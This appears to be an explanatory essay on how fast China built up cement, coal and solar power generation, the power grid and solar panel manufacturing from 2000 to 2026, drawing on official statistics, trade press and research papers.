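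In 2010, all 31 of mainland China's province-level regions made cement, including Tibet. Jiangsu, the largest producer, made 8% of the national total, while Hebei made 23% of the country's steel. New cement plants could also be built quickly wherever construction picked up. Sichuan made 64 million tonnes in 2007, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *13-23 Output of Industrial Products by Region*, and 134 million in 2010, when it was rebuilding after the 2008 earthquake. The increase of 70 million tonnes was slightly more than the United States produced in 2010.

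### China and the American twentieth century

China used more cement from 2011 to 2013 than the United States did in the whole twentieth century. Bill Gates made this comparison famous, taking it from the historian Vaclav Smil. Swanson (2015) checked it for the Washington Post in *How China used more cement in 3 years than the U.S. did* and found it correct. China used about 6.4 billion tonnes in those three years, according to the trade publication International Cement Review, while the United States used about 4.4 billion tonnes from 1900 to 1999, according to USGS figures.

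The official Chinese figures are higher still. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *14-22 Output of Industrial Products* puts output at 2,099 million tonnes in 2011. Output was about 2,210 million tonnes in 2012 and about 2,420 million in 2013, the latter calculated from the growth rate published for 2014, for a three-year total of 6.7 billion. Output is a fair stand-in for use because China exports very little cement, around 5 million tonnes a year by Ritchie's estimate in *China uses as much cement in two years as the US did*. As that title suggests, the claim also holds for two years. China produced 4.9 billion tonnes in 2020 and 2021 together according to the USGS, and the same amount in 2013 and 2014 according to the official figures.

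Global Cement, a trade magazine, leaves China out of its worldwide count of cement plants because data for the country "can be unreliable".

The official totals have also changed after publication. A 2006 USGS summary gave an early figure of 934 million tonnes for 2004, while later tables from the National Bureau of Statistics of China give 967 million. The bureau's *13-22 Output of Industrial Products* first put 2008 output at a round 1,400 million tonnes, which the bureau later raised to 1,424 million. These revisions of 2–4% are far too small to affect the comparison with the United States. That comparison would fail only if about a third of the cement reported for 2011 to 2013 had never been produced.

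Uncounted output in the early years could affect the growth rate more, since thousands of small shaft kilns were hard to track. If the 2000 total left out a tenth of real output, cement output doubled every 8.2 years rather than every 7.6.

Quality is a stronger objection to the three-year claim than fraud. Swanson cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about a third of the cement China uses is low-grade material that other countries wouldn't use. The claim holds for total tonnage, but excluding that third cuts China's 6.4 billion tonnes to 4.3 billion, about equal to the American total for the century.

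Comparing three years of Chinese cement with a century of American use leaves out population. America's 4.4 billion tonnes come to about 16 tonnes per person at its 2000 population. China's output from 2001 to 2014 came to about 15 tonnes for each of its 1.37 billion people. Per person, China took about fourteen years to use what America used in a hundred, which is still very fast but much less startling than three years.

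### After the peak

Cement output fell by about 5% in 2015 as construction slowed. Global Cement's *China in 2018* (2019) reports sales of 2.17 billion tonnes in 2018, down from 2.45 billion in 2014. Output recovered to about 2.4 billion tonnes by 2020, according to the USGS figures that Ritchie uses, then dropped steeply as the property market shrank.

China made 1.693 billion tonnes of cement in 2025, 6.9% less than the year before, according to *2025 Cement Output Drops to 1.693 Billion Tons* (2026) by SunSirs, a commodity data firm. That is 32% below the peak and the lowest total since 2009. China made about 3.5 billion tonnes in 2024 and 2025 together, so two years of its output no longer match the US total for the 20th century.

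China's cement output fell with domestic construction because cement is too heavy and cheap to export on the scale of steel. Steelmakers could sell their surplus abroad, and steel output was about 20% higher in 2025 than in 2015.

Much of the kiln capacity is still there. China had 1.8 billion tonnes of clinker capacity in 2025 and made 1.7 billion tonnes of cement, according to *Cement*, a USGS summary (Hatfield 2026). India made 470 million tonnes of cement with 400 million tonnes of clinker capacity. At India's ratio of cement to clinker capacity, China could have made about 2.1 billion tonnes of cement, some 400 million more than it did. This estimate is rough because the two countries mix different amounts of slag and ash into their cement.

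Capacity closures have so far only kept pace with the decline in output. By Hatfield's rounded figures, clinker capacity and cement output both fell by about 100 million tonnes in 2025. SunSirs expected the industry to benefit in 2026 from government measures to steady investment, but thought a real recovery in profits would depend on how firmly the authorities carried out capacity cuts.

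## Power stations

Heavy industry used 62% of China's electricity in 2007, according to China Energy Portal's *2007 & 2006 detailed electricity statistics*, so the booms in steel and cement required many more power stations. Generating capacity rose from 319 GW at the end of 2000 to 1,525 GW at the end of 2015, and annual generation rose from 1,369 terawatt-hours (TWh) to 5,740 TWh. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, or what a gigawatt of capacity generates in 1,000 hours at full power.

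These totals come from the China Electricity Council, as translated in China Energy Portal's *2016 detailed electricity statistics (update of March 2018)* (2018). The IAEA lists 299 GW under 2000, but that is the council's total for the end of 1999, so 319 GW is the better starting point.

| Source | Capacity, 2000 (GW) | Capacity, 2015 (GW) | Doubling time (years) | Electricity, 2015 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
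| Thermal | 237.5 | 1,005.5 | 7.2 | 4,231 |
| of which coal | – | 900.1 | – | 3,898 |
| Hydro | 79.4 | 319.5 | 7.5 | 1,113 |
| Nuclear | 2.1 | 27.2 | 4.1 | 171 |
| Wind | 0.3 | 130.8 | 1.7 | 186 |
| Solar | 0 | 42.2 | – | 39 |
| Total | 319.3 | 1,525.3 | 6.6 | 5,740 |

Thermal stations burn fuel, nearly always coal in China. The nuclear, wind and solar figures for 2000 come from 林 (2026), *全国太阳能装机16年暴涨4万倍*, an article on the latest Chinese statistical yearbook. Wind and nuclear doubled fastest because they started from almost nothing.

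| Measure | All capacity | Thermal capacity | Electricity generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, 2000–2015 | 6.6 years | 7.2 years | 7.3 years |
| Doubling time, fastest five years | 4.9 years (2003–2008) | 4.7 years (2002–2007) | 5.1 years (2002–2007) |
| Largest one-year addition | 146 GW (2015) | 92 GW (2006) | 547 TWh (2010) |

China's generating capacity grew 2.01-fold and its electricity generation 1.97-fold from 2002 to 2007. Generation had already grown 11.5% in 2002, so the period did not begin in a slump.

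China's generating capacity had doubled faster once before, when it grew from 4.6 GW in 1957 to 13.0 GW in 1962, a doubling time of 3.4 years. But China added less capacity in those five years than in an average month of 2006.

### From shortage to surplus

Statisticians usually express a power station's utilisation as running hours, the number of hours at full power that would produce its actual output for the year. A year has 8,760 hours, but no country's power stations average close to that, because demand drops at night and plants need repairs.

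| Year | Capacity at year end (GW) | Net addition (GW) | Electricity (TWh) | Running hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 319 | 21 | 1,369 | 4,517 |
| 2002 | 357 | 18 | 1,654 | 4,860 |
| 2004 | 442 | 51 | 2,194 | 5,455 |
| 2006 | 624 | 107 | 2,850 | 5,198 |
| 2007 | 718 | 95 | 3,264 | 5,020 |
| 2009 | 874 | 81 | 3,681 | 4,546 |
| 2011 | 1,063 | 96 | 4,731 | 4,730 |
| 2013 | 1,258 | 111 | 5,372 | 4,521 |
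| 2015 | 1,525 | 146 | 5,740 | 3,988 |

China had spare generating capacity when the boom began. Average running hours had fallen from 5,233 in 1994 to 4,393 in 1999, and companies added less than 20 GW a year in 2001 and 2002. Then the new steel mills, cement plants and factories started up. Generation grew 15% in both 2003 and 2004, while capacity grew 10% and 13%. Existing stations covered the difference by running longer, and their average hours in 2004 were the highest since at least 1978. Even so, more than twenty provinces rationed electricity, and many factories moved their shifts to the night or closed for part of the week.

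Power companies responded by rushing to build coal plants. In 2005 they brought about 70 GW into service, nearly the size of the whole British power system, according to *The Coal Industry in China and secondarily India*, an MIT paper written in 2006. The paper cited projections of a similar amount in each of the next two years, but companies opened 104 GW in 2006, of which 92 GW was thermal, and 102 GW in 2007.

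The figure for 2006 is slightly suspect. Openings minus closures that year should have raised total capacity by about 100 GW, but it rose by 107 GW. The Financial Express' *China maintains thirst for power* reports that about 34 GW of the year's new capacity appeared in the last months of 2006, largely because officials acknowledged stations that companies had built illegally. Some of these were probably running before 2006, which would explain the gap. The average net addition from 2005 to 2007, 92 GW a year, is a safer measure of the pace.

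China opened 92 gigawatts (GW) of thermal power capacity in 2006, equivalent to nearly three 600-megawatt (MW) units a week. The World Economic Forum's *What's the future of China's coal power plants?* (2015) puts that year's rate at 1.5 large units a week, which fits if a large unit means about 1,000 MW. A popular version of the record is that China was opening a coal power station every week.

At the start of 2007 the council reported that the shortage had eased further (Asia Pulse, *China's Installed Power Capacity Exceeds 600 GWs in 2006*, 2007). Running hours were already falling. The world financial crisis pushed them below 4,600 in 2009, and they recovered for two years before falling again. Between 2010 and 2015 capacity grew 58% while generation grew only 36%.

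Part of that fall in running hours came from wind and solar, which run for fewer hours than coal plants. But thermal plants also ran less, averaging 5,612 hours in 2006, 5,344 in 2007 and 4,364 in 2015. If they had run for as many hours in 2015 as in 2007, about 790 GW of thermal plant would have produced the same electricity, some 180 GW less than China had on average that year.

Demand had stalled by then. The council reports that generation rose 1% in 2015, while Enerdata's *China's power generation fell in 2015 for first time since 1968* reports a 0.2% fall, using figures from the National Bureau of Statistics of China. The two counts probably cover different sets of plants. Enerdata links the decline to lower steel production and a slowdown in construction.

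### The approvals of 2014 and 2015

Companies kept building coal plants during the surplus because the rules made even unneeded plants profitable. *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?* (Ren, Branstetter et al., 2019) describes two rules that together removed most of the risk. Grid operators gave every coal plant in a province roughly the same number of running hours, and the government set one price for their electricity.

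Suppose a province has 10 GW of coal plants running 5,000 hours a year. If a company opens another gigawatt and demand stays the same, every plant drops to 4,545 hours. The new plant has added nothing useful, but it earns 4,545 hours of sales, nearly all of them taken from its competitors. Simplified, the condition in Ren and colleagues' model for how much a company builds is:

h × (P − c) = F + a

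Here h is the plant's running hours over its life, P is the price of a kilowatt-hour and c is the cost of making one, mostly coal. On the other side, F is the cost of building one more kilowatt and a is the cost of getting permission for it. A company adds capacity until the two sides are equal. The model assumes that investors ignore how their own plant affects h. The researchers checked this assumption with people in the industry, including a power plant's chief executive, who added that if his firm did not build, others would.

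Permits were the main limit on building coal power stations, since regulation or the coal market fixed the other terms. Until November 2014 only the central government could approve a coal power station, and collecting every licence sometimes took years. It then gave this authority to the provinces, whose leaders' promotions depended heavily on local economic growth. The average wait for final approval fell by more than half. Coal prices were also falling faster than the regulated price of electricity, so the profit on each kilowatt-hour grew.

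Provinces approved nearly 200 GW of new coal capacity in 2015, equal to almost a quarter of existing capacity. Using records of 313 projects from June 2013 to March 2016, Ren and colleagues estimate that handing approval powers to the provinces roughly tripled the rate of approval, after controlling for profit margins and running hours. This estimate is weakened by the lack of an unaffected comparison group, since every province received the powers at the same time. Differences between provinces are better evidence. After the handover, provinces that mined more coal approved more coal plants, and this effect accounted for about 54 GW of the 2015 approvals. Local mining had no measurable effect on approvals before the handover.

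Environmental permitting also sped up after provinces took it over in March 2015. According to ISEP (2019), an energy policy group at Johns Hopkins University, the ministry had approved 3.8 plants a month over the previous 38 months, and the provinces approved 11.4 a month over the next 14. The capacity approved each month only roughly doubled, from 4.4 GW to about 8.6 GW, because the average plant shrank from about 1,170 MW to 760 MW.

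Coal plants take about two years to build, so those that opened in 2015 got their permits under the old system, and that year's approvals cannot explain its record net addition of 146 GW. From March 2016 the central government intervened again, and over two years it cancelled or suspended up to 90 GW of coal projects. New thermal capacity fell from 67 GW in 2015 to 50 GW in 2016.

### Building a coal unit

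A coal unit consists of a boiler, a turbine and a generator. Mills grind the coal to dust, and fans blow it into the boiler, where it burns in mid-air. Water running through tubes in the boiler walls turns to steam at high pressure. The steam spins the turbine, which drives the generator, and a condenser then cools the steam back to water for the boiler. Hotter steam at higher pressure yields more electricity from each tonne of coal.

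Most of the boom's large units came in three sizes, 300, 600 and 1,000 MW. Three groups, based in Shanghai, Harbin and Sichuan, made most of the boilers and turbines. They had learned to build the 300 and 600 MW units from American designs licensed from Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering in the early 1980s. For the more efficient units of the 2000s, they licensed designs from firms such as Siemens, Hitachi and Toshiba. The first 1,000 MW unit began operating in late 2006.

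Chinese manufacturers could supply the whole boom, so builders did not have to wait for foreign factories. China made 92 GW of power generation equipment in 2005 and 110 GW in 2006, according to Industrial Info's *China's output of power generation equipment jumps to No. 1*. The 2006 output exceeded the capacity that companies opened in China that year.

Construction crews saved time by overlapping the work. While one crew put up the boiler's steel frame, others built the turbine hall, the chimney and the coal yard. Most sites had at least two identical units, with the second a few months behind the first, so each crew could repeat its job on the next unit. Ren and colleagues report that the government requires companies to build a 300 MW unit within 24 months and a 600 MW unit within 26. Safety tests and a 168-hour trial run follow.

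Coal plants elsewhere took longer. American Electric Power began building its 600 MW Turk plant in Arkansas in 2008 and opened it at the end of 2012. Tata Power's 4,000 MW plant at Mundra in western India also took about four years from closing its loans to generating its first electricity. Indian projects have since slowed. An opinion column in the Deccan Herald, *India's coal revival looks impossible to achieve*, puts the time from financing to first power at about seven years for 24 plants now under construction.

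| | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building time | about 2 years | 4 years (Mundra); about 7 years (recent plants) | about 4 years (Turk) |
| Cost per kilowatt | about $500–700 | about $1,050 (Mundra) | about $3,000 (Turk) |

The costs are rough and the two foreign plants are single examples, but the gaps are wide. The council's spending figures provide a check on the Chinese cost. Companies spent 642 billion yuan on power stations of all kinds in 2006 and 2007 and opened 206 GW, or 3,100 yuan (about $400) per kilowatt. That is probably too low, because the council's later tables cover only the main power companies' spending and the earlier ones may do the same. Cheaper labour and repeated designs helped keep Chinese costs down, and Turk had more pollution equipment than most Chinese plants of the time.

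Construction time mattered more in power than in steel, where China built large mills only somewhat faster than other countries did. China's thermal capacity grew fast enough from 2002 to 2007 to double every 4.7 years. If plants take two years to build, keeping up that rate requires capacity under construction equal to about a third of the capacity already running. The figure rises to four fifths if they take four years, and to 1.8 times running capacity if they take seven, as they recently have in India.

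Many small plants closed as the large ones opened. In 2007 companies shut 20 GW of thermal capacity, more than five times as much as in 2006. The number of thermal units in the council's count fell by 232 that year, while their combined capacity rose by 66 GW. Between 2000 and 2015, the coal needed for each kilowatt-hour delivered to the grid fell by a fifth, from 392 grams to 315.

### Mines, railways and power lines

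Chinese thermal stations burned about half a kilogram of raw coal per kilowatt-hour in 2006, so a gigawatt of capacity running 5,000 hours a year used 2.5 million tonnes. At that rate, the 92 GW of thermal plant opened in 2006 needed about 230 million tonnes a year. Mining companies opened 226 million tonnes of new yearly capacity in 2006, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Construction Size of Main Production Capacity in the Whole Country (2006)*. That was almost enough to supply the new plants, but steelmakers and cement plants also needed more coal that year, so existing mines had to produce more. Mining companies worked on about 950 million tonnes of yearly capacity during 2006, including the 226 million tonnes that opened.

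Most of China's coal lies in the north, around Shanxi and Inner Mongolia, while many of the largest power users are on the coast. The main coal railway, from Datong to the port of Qinhuangdao, carried about 100 million tonnes in 2002 and 400 million in 2010. The increase came mostly from running longer and heavier trains on the existing line, the largest hauling 20,000 tonnes. Ships took much of the coal on to power stations further south.

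China could avoid hauling coal long distances by burning it near the mines, or by damming rivers in the south-west, and sending the electricity instead. A power line loses energy in proportion to the square of the current it carries. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter. China therefore built lines at ever higher voltages. The network of 500-kilovolt lines grew from 77,000 km to 97,000 km in 2007 alone, and reached 158,000 km by 2015. By then China also had 10,600 km of direct-current lines at 800 kilovolts, a voltage that no line in the country had used commercially before 2009.

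The grid's share of spending grew as the surplus of power stations appeared. Companies spent 245 billion yuan on the grid and 323 billion on power stations in 2007. In 2015 they spent 464 billion on the grid and 394 billion on power stations. The capacity of substations, which change electricity from one voltage to another, more than doubled between those years, about the same growth as generation capacity.

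### Larger records since 2015

China's generating capacity kept growing after the coal surplus. *Developments in China's coal-fired power sector* (Minchener, 2010) reported that forecasters around 2010 expected the country to have about 1,500 GW by 2020. China passed that total in 2015 and had 3,897 GW by 2025.

In 2025 China added 315 GW of solar capacity and 119 GW of wind, both records, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The new solar capacity alone was more than twice what China added from all sources in 2015. Total capacity rose by 16.1%, or about 540 GW, more than the country had at the end of 2005. Factories that could mass-produce solar panels made this possible.

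Capacity grew more slowly in percentage terms than in the coal boom. At 16.1% a year it doubles in 4.6 years, compared with 3.7 years at the 2006 rate of 20.6%. From 2015 to 2025 it doubled every 7.4 years on average, somewhat more slowly than from 2000 to 2015.

Electricity use grew more slowly still, from 5,693 TWh in 2015 to 10,370 TWh in 2025, a doubling time of 11.6 years. The 2025 figure comes from *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), a report by the Chinese credit rating agency 联合资信.

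Solar power accounts for much of the difference between capacity and electricity generated. A solar farm gets near full capacity only around midday under a clear sky and produces nothing at night, while a coal plant can run at any hour as long as it has fuel. In 2025 China's solar farms averaged the equivalent of 1,088 hours at full capacity, wind farms 1,979, thermal plants 4,147 and nuclear plants 7,809. A gigawatt of solar therefore generated 1.1 TWh and a gigawatt of thermal plant 4.1 TWh, nearly four times as much. Thermal plants could have generated more if customers had needed it. If they had run as many hours as in 2006, the ratio would have been about five to one.

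Factories' electricity use is measured in terawatt-hours, so the electricity that new plants could generate in a year is a better guide than their capacity to how much industry they can support. The last column of the table shows each source's new capacity multiplied by its average running hours in that year. For 2025, all new capacity except wind and solar is counted as thermal.

| Year | New capacity (GW) | Wind and solar share | Electricity it could generate in a year (TWh) |
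|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 104 | 1% | about 560 |
| 2015 | 132 | 34% | about 460 |
| 2025 | 550 | 80% | about 1,050 |

By this measure, the power stations opened in 2015 added less electricity than those opened in 2006, despite their larger capacity. This is partly because the surplus reduced coal plants' running hours in 2015. If thermal plants had run for as many hours as in 2006, the 2015 figure would be about 540 TWh, still slightly below the 2006 figure. The capacity opened in 2025 was more than five times that of 2006 but added only about twice as much electricity.

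Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity in 2025 and supplied 22% of its electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Companies in China also opened 78 GW of coal plants that year, out of 97 GW worldwide, according to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10-year global high in 2025*. The council counted 54 GW for 2015. Yet thermal plants generated less electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and each ran 232 fewer hours on average. Many of the new coal plants will serve largely as backup for evenings and calm days.

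Capacity additions have slowed in 2026. Companies opened 158.7 GW in the first half of the year, more than in any full year up to 2015, according to *截至6月底 全国累计发电装机容量增长10.8%* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 人民日报海外版. This included 72 GW of solar, 39 GW of wind and 38 GW of thermal plant. In July solar overtook coal as China's largest source of capacity, with 1,286 GW against 1,285 GW, as 林 reports.

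Capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, according to energy administration figures reported in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). Solar capacity grew by about 130 GW in ten months, far more slowly than in 2025. Average running hours over the same period were 2,406, down 214 from a year earlier.

The council still expects about 400 GW of new capacity in 2026, according to SXCoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). In February, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (廖, 2026) reported the council's estimate that the year's new plants would add only about 100 GW of effective capacity, roughly as much as the expected rise in peak demand.

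## Solar panel manufacturing

Chinese firms made 3 MW of solar cells in 2000 and 660 GW in 2025, about 220,000 times as much. The industry measures output by the power the cells could generate in full sunlight, so a factory that makes 1 GW a year can equip one 1 GW solar farm a year. Most of the doublings came before 2010, while the industry was still small.

### From quartz to panel

Nearly all solar panels use cells made from crystalline silicon, and making them takes four steps. The first step is polysilicon, an extremely pure form of the element. Smelters heat quartz with carbon to about 1,700°C to get silicon metal that is at least 98% pure, but solar cells need at least 99.9999%. The American chemistry magazine C&EN's *Solar's supply problem* (2022) describes how plants combine the metal with hydrogen chloride to make a liquid called trichlorosilane:

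Si + 3 HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

Distillation removes the impurities from the liquid. The plant then mixes the liquid's vapour with hydrogen and passes it over thin rods of hot silicon. The reaction runs in reverse, and the rods thicken as pure silicon settles on them.

Wafer factories melt the polysilicon and either pull a single large crystal out of the melt or let the silicon set in a mould, then saw the block into slices thinner than a fifth of a millimetre. Cell factories add traces of other elements to each slice so that one side has extra electrons, then coat it and print silver contacts on it. When sunlight knocks electrons loose, they flow out through the contacts as a current. Module factories wire the cells together and seal them behind glass to make modules, which most people call solar panels.

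| Chinese output | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon (tonnes) | under 100 | under 100 | about 45,000 | about 165,000 | 1.3 million |
| Wafers (GW) | – | – | about 11 | about 48 | 680 |
| Cells (GW) | 0.003 | 0.128 | 12.9 | about 41 | 660 |
| Modules (GW) | – | – | 12.4 | about 45 | 575–620 |

The cell and module figures up to 2010 come from the Earth Policy Institute's *The Great Transition*. Those for 2025 come mainly from the *China 2025 Country Update* by IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research programme. The other figures are rounded totals from Chinese industry statistics, and counts for the same year can differ by 10–20%.

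Early figures for wafers and modules are patchy. In 2007 Chinese firms made 1.3 GW of modules and 1.2 GW of cells, so module output was probably close to cell output in earlier years too.

Both figures for modules in 2025 come from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, and the higher one appeared first. The later, lower figure of 574.5 GW is better for comparing 2025 with 2024. TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* reports it as a fall of 8.4%, which implies 627 GW in 2024, the same total that IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (2025) gives.

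### Growth before and after 2010

Cells have the longest record of the four steps, so the three measures here use cell output.

| Period | Doubling time, whole period | Doubling time, fastest five years | Largest one-year addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | 1.1 years | 8 months (2003–2008) | 11.5 GW (2011) |
| 2000–2010 | 10 months | 8 months (2003–2008) | 7.7 GW (2010) |
| 2010–2015 | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 11.5 GW (2011) |
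| 2010–2025 | 2.6 years | about 1.9 years (2018–2023) | about 215 GW (2023) |

China at least doubled its output every year from 2004 to 2010 (Roney, Earth Policy Institute, 2011). In 2011, output grew by 89%.

The eight-month doubling time starts from 13 MW, the output of a single small factory, and the humanoid robot figures also start from a small base. The figures after 2010 are stronger evidence of rapid growth. China already made about half of the world's cells in 2010, and its output still doubled every 2.6 years over the next fifteen years, faster than steel output grew in its best five years.

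China's solar cell output doubled every ten months in the five years after 2006, while its steel output doubled every 3.4 years between 2000 and 2005. Market share does not explain the difference, because China made 14% of the world's cells in 2006 and a similar 15% of its steel in 2000. Cell output grew faster because the industry was still small, with only 2.5 GW produced worldwide in 2006. Production outside China was also growing quickly, doubling every 1.8 years between 2000 and 2010.

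The quantities of material were also small. A 2010 panel weighed about 20 kilograms and produced 250 to 300 watts, so all the panels China made that year weighed about a million tonnes. Chinese mills made more than 600 times that weight of steel. By 2025 China's annual output of panels weighed about 25 million tonnes.

### Why solar factories multiplied faster than steel mills

Solar firms could grow in small steps. A cell or module plant can be as small as 100 MW a year and cost a few million dollars, according to the IEA's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022). By contrast, Baosteel's Zhanjiang steel mill had a budget of nearly $7 billion. A solar firm could open one production line, sell its output and use the profits to buy an identical line. Around 2010 a typical cell line made roughly 30 MW a year, so the growth in that year alone equaled the output of about 250 lines.

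The whole solar industry was cheap to build. The IEA estimates that China invested over $50 billion in solar factories in the decade after 2011, while the budgets of the three coastal steel mills alone add up to about $26 billion.

In the early years Chinese firms bought their machines abroad, often as complete production lines that the supplier installed and tested. This let them start manufacturing without first learning to design the equipment. In 2008 ten companies in Germany, the United States, Switzerland and Japan had almost 90% of the world market for solar manufacturing equipment.

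The customers were abroad too. From 2004 Germany offered owners of solar panels a generous fixed price, guaranteed for twenty years, for every kilowatt-hour they fed into the grid. Spain and Italy later adopted similar schemes. German capacity grew from 0.4 GW at the end of 2003 to 17.6 GW at the end of 2010. China had installed only 0.8 GW by then, equal to less than 4% of the capacity of the cells it had made since 2000. Steelmakers' growth depended mostly on demand from Chinese builders and factories, whereas solar firms could sell into a market that foreign governments had quickly created. Panels were easy to export because they are valuable for their weight. At 2011 prices a tonne sold for roughly $17,000, about 200 times the price of a tonne of cement.

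Foreign investors supplied much of the early money. Shi Zhengrong, a scientist who had trained in Australia, founded the panel maker Suntech in Wuxi. The company opened its first 10 MW line in 2002 and listed on the New York Stock Exchange in December 2005. Seven more Chinese solar firms had listed in New York by the end of 2007. Agriculture XPRT's *Solar Cell Production Jumps 50 Percent in 2007* counted more than 400 solar companies in China at about that time.

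Chinese machinery makers then replaced the foreign suppliers. By 2011 they had a significant share of the Chinese market for crystal furnaces and for the laminating machines that seal panels (Xu, Dou and colleagues, 2012, *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2011*). By 2021 all of the world's ten largest equipment makers were Chinese. The IEA found that European and American machines cost three to four times as much as Chinese and South-East Asian ones. Solar firms no longer depended on how fast a few foreign suppliers could expand, which could have limited their growth.

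### Polysilicon, the slow step

A cell or module factory takes three to twelve months from announcement to opening in most countries, according to the IEA. A polysilicon plant takes 12 to 40 months, with the shortest times in China, and then needs more time to reach full output. It is a chemical works that has to handle corrosive gases without contaminating the product. The IEA found that a new polysilicon plant usually can't attract loans unless it makes at least 10,000 tonnes a year, which means an investment of $200–400 million.

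As with steel mills and power stations, slower building means that more capacity must be under construction at once. If capacity doubles every T years and a plant takes L years to build, everything due to run L years from now must already be running or under construction, so the multiple of running capacity needed is:

2^(L/T) − 1

Chinese cell output doubled every nine months between 2005 and 2010. Cell factories took six months to build, so makers needed capacity under construction equal to about 60% of what they already had. At the same growth rate, a polysilicon industry whose plants took two years to build would have needed more than five times its running capacity under construction. Investment on that scale would have required great confidence in future demand.

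Until the mid-2000s, most polysilicon went to makers of computer chips, and solar firms relied partly on their leftovers. Then German demand for solar panels rose sharply. World solar installations doubled in 2004, but the established polysilicon producers in Europe, the United States and Japan could not expand for another two to four years. The price of polysilicon rose from about $30 a kilogram in 2003 to almost $400 in 2008. Growth in installations slowed to about 20% in 2005 and 16% in 2006, which the IEA attributes to the shortage.

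Judging by China's supply figures for 2011, panels then took about 7 grams of polysilicon per watt. At $400 a kilogram, that much silicon would have cost $2.80, at a time when panels sold for less than $5 a watt. Few firms paid the full price for all their silicon, since many had long-term contracts at much lower prices.

The polysilicon shortage also helped thin-film panels, which use a thin layer of another material instead. Their market share rose from 4% in 2003 to 17% in 2009. It fell in 2010 once polysilicon was plentiful again, according to Greentech Media's *PV News Annual Data Collection Results*.

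High prices drew Chinese firms into making their own polysilicon. Output rose from under 100 tonnes in 2005 to 84,000 tonnes in 2011, when China became the largest producer but still had to import another 64,600 tonnes. Chinese firms had first built the steps that were quick to set up and relied on foreign plants for polysilicon, the slow step, much as the steelmakers relied on foreign mines.

### The fall in price

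Solar panels are a standard example of a learning curve, a steady fall in price each time cumulative output (everything the industry has ever made) doubles. A thesis, *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016), puts the fall for silicon panels at about 20% per doubling over 35 years. After n doublings the price is:

P = P₀ × 0.8ⁿ

The same thesis gives prices of €25 a watt in 1980 and under €0.50 in 2014. World cumulative output doubled about thirteen and a half times between those years, which implies that prices fell about 25% per doubling. This may be higher than the 20% figure because 2014 prices were still low after a glut. A range of 20–25% is safer than either figure alone.

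Solar module prices can differ greatly from the learning curve for years. Between 2007 and 2011 world cumulative output doubled three times, which should have cut prices by about half, but the price of Chinese modules fell by three quarters, from 36 yuan a watt to 9. The 2007 price was unusually high because silicon was scarce, and the 2011 price was unusually low because supply had outgrown demand.

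Larger factories, thinner wafers and more efficient cells lowered the cost of solar panels. Polysilicon use per watt fell by almost 60% between 2010 and 2021. Cheaper panels raised demand, particularly where governments paid a fixed price for solar electricity, because each drop in panel prices increased the owner's profit until officials lowered the payment.

It is harder to show that production itself caused the fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares learning curves with a rival rule in which cost falls at a steady rate over time. When output grows at a constant rate, cumulative output rises in step with time, and both rules fit the data about equally well. The paper also suggests that the classic figure of a 20% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output, drawn from studies of other industries, may reflect a biased choice of examples.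 If the rival rule is right, building solar factories twice as fast would not make panels cheaper any sooner.

### The bust of 2011 to 2013

In 2010 Trina and Yingli, two of the large Chinese panel makers, had gross margins of over 30%. Firms throughout the industry expanded, and because new lines took less than a year to build, they came into production at about the same time. Chinese cell output rose from 12.9 GW in 2010 to 24.3 GW in 2011.

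Demand in Europe then shrank as governments, to limit costs, cut the high prices they had promised for solar electricity. New installations in the European Union fell from 22 GW in 2011 to 10 GW in 2013. Wafer prices fell 41% in 2011. Xu and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of China's small and medium module makers had stopped production, and only 10–20% of solar businesses were working normally or close to it. The United States put tariffs on Chinese cells in 2012. The European Union imposed duties in 2013 but soon replaced them, for most firms, with a minimum price.

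Suntech had borrowed heavily to become the world's largest panel maker, with 2.4 GW of capacity. In March 2013 it failed to repay $541 million of bonds, and a court in Wuxi began bankruptcy proceedings against its main subsidiary. Another Chinese solar company, Shunfeng, bought the subsidiary and kept its factories running.

LDK, a wafer maker that started in 2005, raised about $470 million in New York in 2007. While silicon was scarce, it began building a polysilicon plant designed to make 15,000 tonnes a year, but the polysilicon price collapsed before the plant was producing much. LDK missed a bond payment in April 2013, and its parent company went into provisional liquidation in 2014. Its failure shows that when a plant takes a long time to build, a firm that invests when prices are highest may not start selling until the shortage is over.

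Total Chinese cell output fell by only 1% in 2012 and grew by 11% in 2013. The IEA found that the bankruptcies did not slow the spread of solar power, because the world's remaining factories could still make more panels than customers wanted.

The Chinese government then created demand at home. It had introduced a national fixed price for solar electricity in 2011, and in July 2013 it set a target of more than 35 GW of solar capacity by 2015. China installed 3.7 GW in 2012 and 11.3 GW in 2013. Domestic installations equalled 44% of the country's module output in 2013, up from 4% in 2010. China's share of the world's new installations rose from 12% in 2012 to almost 45% in 2016, and manufacturers returned to profit.

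### The expansion after 2020

By 2020 China had a near-monopoly at all four steps, according to *China's Photovoltaic Industry*, a credit rating agency's commentary (Wang, Deng and Zheng, 2026). Polysilicon nevertheless became scarce again. Prices as low as $6–10 a kilogram had driven many producers out of business between 2018 and early 2020, and PV Tech's *Polysilicon the key factor in 2020 PV industry supply* explains that idled plants could not restart quickly. An explosion in 2020 then shut a Chinese plant with 8% of the world's capacity. The price rose from $10 a kilogram in January 2021 to $34 in April 2022.

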